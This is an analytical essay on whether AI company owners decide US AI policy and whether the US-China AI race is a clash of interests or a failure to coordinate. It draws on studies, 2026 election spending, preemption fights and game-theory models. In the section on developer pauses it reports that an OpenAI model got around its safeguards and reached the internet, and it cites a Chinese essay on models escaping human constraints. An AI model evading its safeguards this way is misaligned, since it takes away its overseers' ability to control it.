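Waiting for a coup to find out whether a government still needs its soldiers' consent would be dangerous. Legislators could find out earlier by estimating how many people would have to cooperate for the government to use force against a crowd. If that number fell from thousands of soldiers to a few technicians, the public would lose most of the leverage it has from soldiers' ability to refuse orders, even if no order had yet been given.

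## Whether wealth decides AI policy

Most people exercise political power by voting, and votes are supposed to count equally however rich the voter is. Class and elite theorists doubt that they do, and predict that when the owners of AI companies and the public want different policies, the owners will usually get their way. Pluralists expect owners to win some disputes and lose others, depending on who organises and who cares most about the issue.

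### A test on 1,779 policies

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of these predictions for American policy in general. They used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning people richer than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded which side powerful interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years.

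Gilens and Page found that the wishes of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when taken alone. When they held the other two groups' wishes constant, the influence of middle-income people almost vanished. A policy change had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most of them wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Interest groups had about as much influence as the affluent. A change had a 16 per cent chance of adoption when five powerful groups strongly opposed it and a 47 per cent chance when groups strongly favoured it.

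Ordinary people still often got what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them (89.6 per cent). On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87 times, which is nearly an even split. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. The government made 40 of the 107 changes that only they favoured (37 per cent) and 20 of the 78 that only the middle favoured (26 per cent). Branham and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but by the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 per cent of the time.

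The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. If 55 per cent of middle-income people and 75 per cent of the affluent support a policy, Branham and colleagues count the groups as agreeing, while Gilens and Page count the greater support among the affluent as a possible reason for the policy's success. That difference in support may well matter, since even where the two groups agreed, the outcome depended somewhat on which group felt more strongly.

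The political scientist Peter Enns has criticised the result for over a decade. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class. More recently, he has attributed Gilens's central finding to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data (*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?*, 2026).

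Suppose that among policies the rich like more than the middle class does, those with 30 per cent middle-class support pass 30 per cent of the time, and those with 40 per cent support pass 40 per cent of the time. Among policies the middle class likes more, those with 60 per cent middle-class support pass 30 per cent of the time, and those with 70 per cent support pass 40 per cent of the time. Within each set of policies, those with more middle-class support pass more often. But if we combine the two sets, policies that most of the middle class wants do no better than policies it dislikes. In this example, the middle class has some influence, but so do the rich, since their support makes up for weaker middle-class support. The paradox can therefore show that ordinary people have some influence, but not that everyone has equal influence.

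Gilens (2016) defended the result against another critic, Omar Bashir, arguing that the similarity between the two groups' preferences gives no reason to think the estimates are biased. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better overall, though the results vary considerably. The rich probably have an advantage, but a smaller one than Gilens and Page's headline result implies.

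None of this is direct evidence about the owners of AI companies. The "affluent" in the study had household incomes of about $146,000, which is not rich by San Francisco standards. The finding on interest groups is more relevant, and Branham and colleagues' count of wins does not contradict it. Business groups had a slight tendency to oppose what the public wanted. Gilens and Page also found that even changes with 80 per cent support passed only about 43 per cent of the time. This is because the American system makes laws easier to block than to pass, which helps companies that want no new rules.

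### Lobbying and campaign money

Between elections, companies try to influence policy mainly by lobbying. For 2024, Meta disclosed spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, which for Meta includes many besides AI, and leave out most advertising. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that American Edge, a group Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, planned to spend at least $1 million on advertisements for a single measure in 2025.

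Spending on the 2026 elections was much larger. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz finance, wants a single, light set of national rules. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had started its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

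The two main groups fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First, which had Anthropic's money, had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

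The $8 million may still have been a good investment if it frightened other legislators, though it did not frighten all of them. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The attack on Bores also set off the staff protest at OpenAI that led Brockman to withhold his second $25 million.

### What the money bought

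Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that the safety groups had "won big" while the industry's groups had fallen flat. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were in safe seats. If 38 of the 48 would have won anyway, the money could have changed the result in at most ten races.

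Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. It and a closely linked group together spent $4.8 million backing a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two other Republicans it backed, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. But these defeats came in a Democratic landslide that even much larger spending did not stop. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly every statewide race there, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

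Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. But donors may settle for access instead of a promise. NDTV Profit points out that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to stop or weaken a bill.

Voters had a more direct say over data centres. Hashim reports that on 3 November they passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting such projects, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

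These votes are the strongest evidence here against the class theory, because every large developer needs data centres. If the theory is right, companies should be able to have state governments reverse the decisions, or to move the projects to places that need the tax revenue. If they do so cheaply, the votes will have changed little except where companies build. In a warning to investors that Hashim quotes, Goldman Sachs said that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American capacity. That would be a serious loss, but it is only a forecast.

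### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

The federal government can override state laws, a power called preemption, and usually does so by setting a national rule in their place. In 2024 Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, suggested a pause on state AI laws without a national rule to replace them. Early in 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration to override state laws in some form.

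That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill, which would need only a simple majority in the Senate. Such bills must concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new grants for internet access. States that took the money would have had to stop regulating AI.

The proposed ban on state AI regulation was opposed by groups that seldom agree. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents. Many Republican governors and attorneys general also objected, some because they distrusted technology companies and others because they wanted to protect the states' powers. Anthropic's Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument"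 because Congress had no national rules ready.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She dropped it within a day, as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* recounts. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was certain to fail. Still, the owners lost despite having a friendly president and friendly majorities in both houses.

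They soon tried again by other means. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal grants. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that Republican Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He plans to bring the bill back.

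Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

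In Congress, supporters of overriding state AI laws have had to concede more over time. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override in a draft bill (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar new state rules for the largest developers only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing an override combined with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

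| Who | What they wanted | What they had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | A federal override of state AI laws | No override, but no federal AI safety law either |
| Anthropic | No override without national rules | No override and no national rules |
| The Trump administration | An override with light national rules | An executive order and lawsuits, with some effect on states |
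| State lawmakers in both parties | Freedom to write their own rules | That freedom, under federal pressure |
| Most of the public | Safety rules, even if they slow AI down | Rules in a few states, such as California and New York |

Pluralists can cite the 99–1 vote, in which a broad coalition beat some of the richest companies in the world on an issue those companies cared about. Class theorists can point out that Congress had not passed safety rules for the most capable models, although about 80 per cent of American adults told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly. By Gilens and Page's figures, however, more than half of policy changes with that much support are not adopted within four years, so we can explain the delay without assuming that developers have special influence.

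### When owners disagree

Anthropic's money supported candidates whom Brockman's money was used to oppose, which is a problem for a theory that treats owners as one class. Conflict among owners is consistent with Marx's account, in which competition is central. Poulantzas argued that the state needs some independence because owners can't agree among themselves. But if owners want opposite laws, the claim that policy follows their wishes doesn't help predict policy unless it specifies which owners.

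Some of the owners' disagreement is about tactics, and their public statements made them look less united than they were. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the ten-year ban came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, which was less experienced and simply asked for what it wanted. The larger companies also wanted the ban, the lobbyist said, but feared looking greedy. Microsoft did not mention an override in its public submission to the administration, yet a lobbyist working for it reportedly pushed for the ban a few months later. Anthropic opposed the ban while belonging to TechNet, a trade association that had suggested something similar.

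The split between Anthropic and OpenAI's president over safety rules looks more substantial, since both sides spent tens of millions of dollars on it. It gave people who want regulation a wealthy ally, and perhaps they needed one. If safety laws pass only when a developer pays for the campaign, ordinary voters have less power than the pluralists think, because they are choosing between policies sponsored by different owners. Opposition to the ban on state laws is some evidence against this, because it came not only from Anthropic but also from unions, churches and governors, who had their own reasons and their own supporters.

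The class theory therefore needs testing on policies that would hurt all the owners, and the next Congress may consider some. Democrats on the congressional tax committees have made taxes on AI and data centres a priority, including ending a tax break that lets companies deduct investments faster, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trahan has also drafted a bill to make developers liable when their AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. OpenAI and Anthropic both stand to lose from these measures.

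### What the next Congress could show

The 2026 elections are weak evidence about who makes AI policy. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters, but they may have voted as they would have anyway. Both super PACs also mostly stayed out of the general election, so the landslide reveals little about what their money can do. Elections also only decide who will vote on laws, which must still be passed and enforced.

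Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A safety bill could therefore fail even if most voters and most members of Congress wanted it. Such a failure would show how hard it is to pass laws in America, but it might not show how strong the developers are.

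The text of a bill that passes would be more informative, because the parties have already said what they want. In December 2026 the head of CCIA was still asking for a consistent national standard, while Fiefia wanted states to keep control of matters such as child safety and fraud (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If Congress overrides state laws and requires little of developers in return, most of the owners will have won. If it requires outside testing and leaves stricter state laws in place, they will have lost, unless the agency in charge gets too little money to do the work.

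Researchers could also compare the AI votes of members Leading the Future supported with those of similar members it did not support. They would have to account for the members' earlier views, since the group presumably chose people who already agreed with it. A member who changed position after receiving support would be better evidence that the money influenced votes.

Trump's decisions could also help show whether wealth decides AI policy. He may oppose binding rules because his donors do, or because he sincerely believes such rules would help China. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028. If Trump vetoed a bill while the companies opposed it and signed much the same bill once they stopped, their influence would be hard to deny. If he signed it while they were still fighting it, that would be evidence against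 the class theory, because the owners would have failed despite having nearly every advantage.

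## Whether the AI race is a clash of interests or a failure to coordinate

Trump has said publicly that the United States must beat China in AI. Realists, who believe states race when their interests conflict, would expect any president to think so. Others think the rivals would all prefer to go slower and are racing only because none of them can count on the rest to slow down. Either view can be right, depending on the conditions. In a simple example, the deciding condition is how likely the race is to end in disaster.

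### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Suppose two rivals can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race, and each gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

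Now suppose that any racing, by one side or both, brings a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both with 0. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 4(1 − *d*), which is 3.6 if *d* is 0.1 but only 2 if *d* is 0.5. When *d* is above 0.25, this is less than the 3 each side gets if both hold back, so a side that expects the other to hold back should do the same. But a side that expects the other to race should still race, because 1 − *d* is better than 0, so the problem becomes whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

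The greater the danger, the less they need to trust each other. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *d*)/(3*d*). At *d* = 0.3, each side has to be at least 78 per cent sure that the other will hold back, and at *d* = 0.5 only 33 per cent.

An outsider who sees both sides racing can't tell which situation they are in, because racing is the best reply to racing in either situation. One confident government is enough to start a race. If American leaders put *d* at 0.1 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.4, the Americans will race regardless and the Chinese will race because the Americans do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the example, accepting a 15 per cent risk would be rational.

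In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that its supporters overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the second claim is right, a government that races in the hope of a payoff of 4 will probably get 1.

### Teams that cut corners

Real rivals can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

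A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there is more enmity or there are more teams.

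The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so the largest possible capability gap counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
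| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities. A leader with a big advantage can then take full precautions and stay ahead, but one with a close rival can't. At *e* = 1, a team ahead by 0.3 will choose a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't cut its precautions in response to a close rival.

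The race is usually more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities and when more teams compete, but both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

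The result about knowledge is easy to misapply to arms control because it concerns how capable rivals are, while rivals with a trust problem need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. An inspector who reported only on precautions would help with trust without revealing who was ahead. The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot respond to one another. In a 2026 model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a low risk keeps them racing, a high risk rules racing out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm cannot slow down in response to a rival's slowdown if it cannot see it.

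Fewer teams would usually mean less danger, which is an argument for merging AI projects. But merging them would also leave fewer people in charge of the technology, which is the dilemma Cotra raised.

### Newer models and an experiment

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when two states would each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allowed the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Four outcomes are possible. If the harm is small, both states race, and if it is extremely large, both stop even without trusting each other. In between, either they face a trust problem, or the leader stops while the other state keeps going, hoping to overtake it.

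Near-equal rivals are the most tempted to race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. States are more willing to stop when winning brings less of an advantage, or when they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence soon. Every impressive new model reduces that doubt, which makes coordination harder in 2026. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the argument depends on how leaders judge the danger, not on that affiliation. The paper's evidence that alarm is growing comes mostly from polls and open letters.

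Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Unsafe steps also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

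The experimenters predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a taste for risk would explain who played unsafely. Neither prediction held up. The other player's behaviour mattered most, and the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind made a statistically significant difference in only one of the two fullest analyses. These patterns came from exploring the data afterwards, so they need to be replicated. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides. Still, people who copy their opponent's last move are behaving as they would in a trust problem.

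### Chips and copied models

American chip policy looks more like a clash of interests. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The following month the government barred sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools to make them. A country that only wanted to protect itself against an accident would have little reason to seek the largest possible lead.

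In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December he said he would allow the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent. His officials argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20. Both governments evidently cared about that dependence, but a government that cared only about its lead would not have traded part of it for a share of Nvidia's sales.

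The two countries also quarrel over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

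If the official is right, the usual argument against an American slowdown is weaker than it seems, because developers who depend on copying American models would find it hard to overtake the companies that make them. The argument is stronger if distillation is only one factor in those developers' progress.

### Diplomacy

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. They set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had written before the meeting that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

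The channel is useful, but it is weak evidence for either view of the race, because even enemies with opposed interests want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 but kept building missiles.

Both governments had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown that month. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. That charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety and keep its export controls, which to Beijing looks like an offer to stop the race while the United States is ahead.

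In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials are among the journal's main readers, so the essay is less likely than a summit speech to be a show for foreigners. It suggests that some people near the top in China put *d* well above zero, though warning about a danger is much easier than giving up computing capacity to avoid it.

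Britain is trying to turn such worries into an agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of criminals' hands. None of these would directly limit how fast anyone develops AI. That may make the compact easier to sign, but signing it would then be weak evidence that a state was willing to slow down.

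Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also admitted the world could not wait for the summit. His position suits British interests, because Britain cannot win a race against the United States and China but could be hurt by one. Trump doesn't share his alarm. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

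Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found no language of competition or rivalry about AI in 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. He takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive tension between the great powers. But the United States imposed its chip ban in the same period, which suggests that governments can sign cooperative documents and still compete just as hard.

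### Why developers race, and their promises to slow down

Developers have usually justified racing by saying that somebody worse would otherwise win. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that not building AI means losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he adds that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better safety practices, especially when it leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day in November as Amodei's second essay, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

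These reasons are convenient for companies that make money by racing, but developers' statements about slowing down also fit a trust problem. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. A company that wanted to hold back only if its rivals did would say the same.

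A promise to cooperate has little effect if its conditions are never met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that came close to AGI before it did, but it has never acted on this promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly criticizes Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same.

Both companies have since delayed some training without waiting for the other to do the same. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November until at least January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make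 later models more capable.

The pauses are small and hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over the six generations of models he imagines, the waits would add up to 84 days. But a fixed wait would matter more if progress sped up, because 14 days adds about 16 per cent to a generation that takes 90 days and more than doubles one that takes ten. During each wait, the company could still use its older models for the research.

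Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. Whether this should count against Amodei depends on the kind of slowdown. A leader that stops alone gives up part of its lead, whereas a law that slows everyone equally preserves it. Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own and is asking for a law, with a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI would prefer an agreement among developers, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for violations.

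### When getting ahead matters as much as being safe

Realists have a good reply to the payoff example, which is that states also care how their payoffs compare with those of other states. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state values cooperation less when its partner gains more from it, because the partner might use that advantage against it later. Suppose each side adds half a point for every point by which it leads and subtracts half a point for every point by which it trails. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is now worth 6(1 − *d*), so restraint is the best reply to restraint only when *d* is above 0.5, rather than 0.25 as before.

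Trust also becomes harder, because a state that holds back while the other races now has a negative payoff. At *d* = 0.6, each side previously had to be 22 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself, and now it has to be 67 per cent sure. Two governments that both feared disaster could therefore keep racing, and neither would blame a misunderstanding. Fearon's commitment problem makes trust harder still, since a state that gets ahead may not keep its earlier promises.

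But the reply only raises the threshold. The example also treats a disaster as no worse than getting nothing, which is far too mild if the disaster could kill everyone. If each side values a disaster at −6 instead of 0, the threshold falls back to 0.25. The realist argument is therefore strongest for dangers a country could survive, such as a wave of cyberattacks, and weakest for the loss of control that Burnham and *Qiushi* describe.

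On the evidence up to December 2026, the race among American developers looks more like a trust problem, since their leaders say much the same things about the danger and both companies have accepted at least a small sacrifice. The race between the American and Chinese governments looks more like a clash of interests, because Trump talks about winning and China objects to any deal that keeps it in second place. Part of the difference may be that Trump puts *d* lower than Amodei does, and a mistake theorist would hope to change that with better evidence.

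### Restraint and the response to it

The most informative test would be for one side to hold back in a way the other can verify. We would expect the other side to hold back too if the race is a trust problem, and to take advantage if it is a clash of interests.

Nuclear history has examples of both. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and within two months the two superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty left out underground tests because the three countries could not agree on inspections. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests for about a year and a half, but the United States went on testing. Restraint that nobody can check has a worse record. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in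 1972, then secretly expanded its programme.

Anthropic's delay could be a small test of this kind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the access an employee would have, which could let them confirm that training had not started. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. If OpenAI answered a confirmed delay with one of its own, and the two companies repeated this several times, that would strongly support the trust reading. A single six-week delay will show little, since OpenAI may have fixed its own schedule months earlier.

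The United States could offer China more chips in exchange for limits on the most dangerous research, with inspections in both countries. If Washington refused to make any such offer because it would shrink the American lead, even if its own experts trusted the inspections, that would support the realists. If China turned down a generous offer because it would not allow inspections, the reason might be secrecy or ambition. To tell which, observers would need to see whether China accepted less intrusive checks, such as counting chips.

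A serious accident would also be informative, because it would raise both governments' estimates of *d*. If they then agreed on limits they had rejected a year earlier, their earlier view of the danger was probably the obstacle. If they accepted that the danger was real, could check each other's conduct and still raced, it would be hard to keep calling the race a failure to coordinate.
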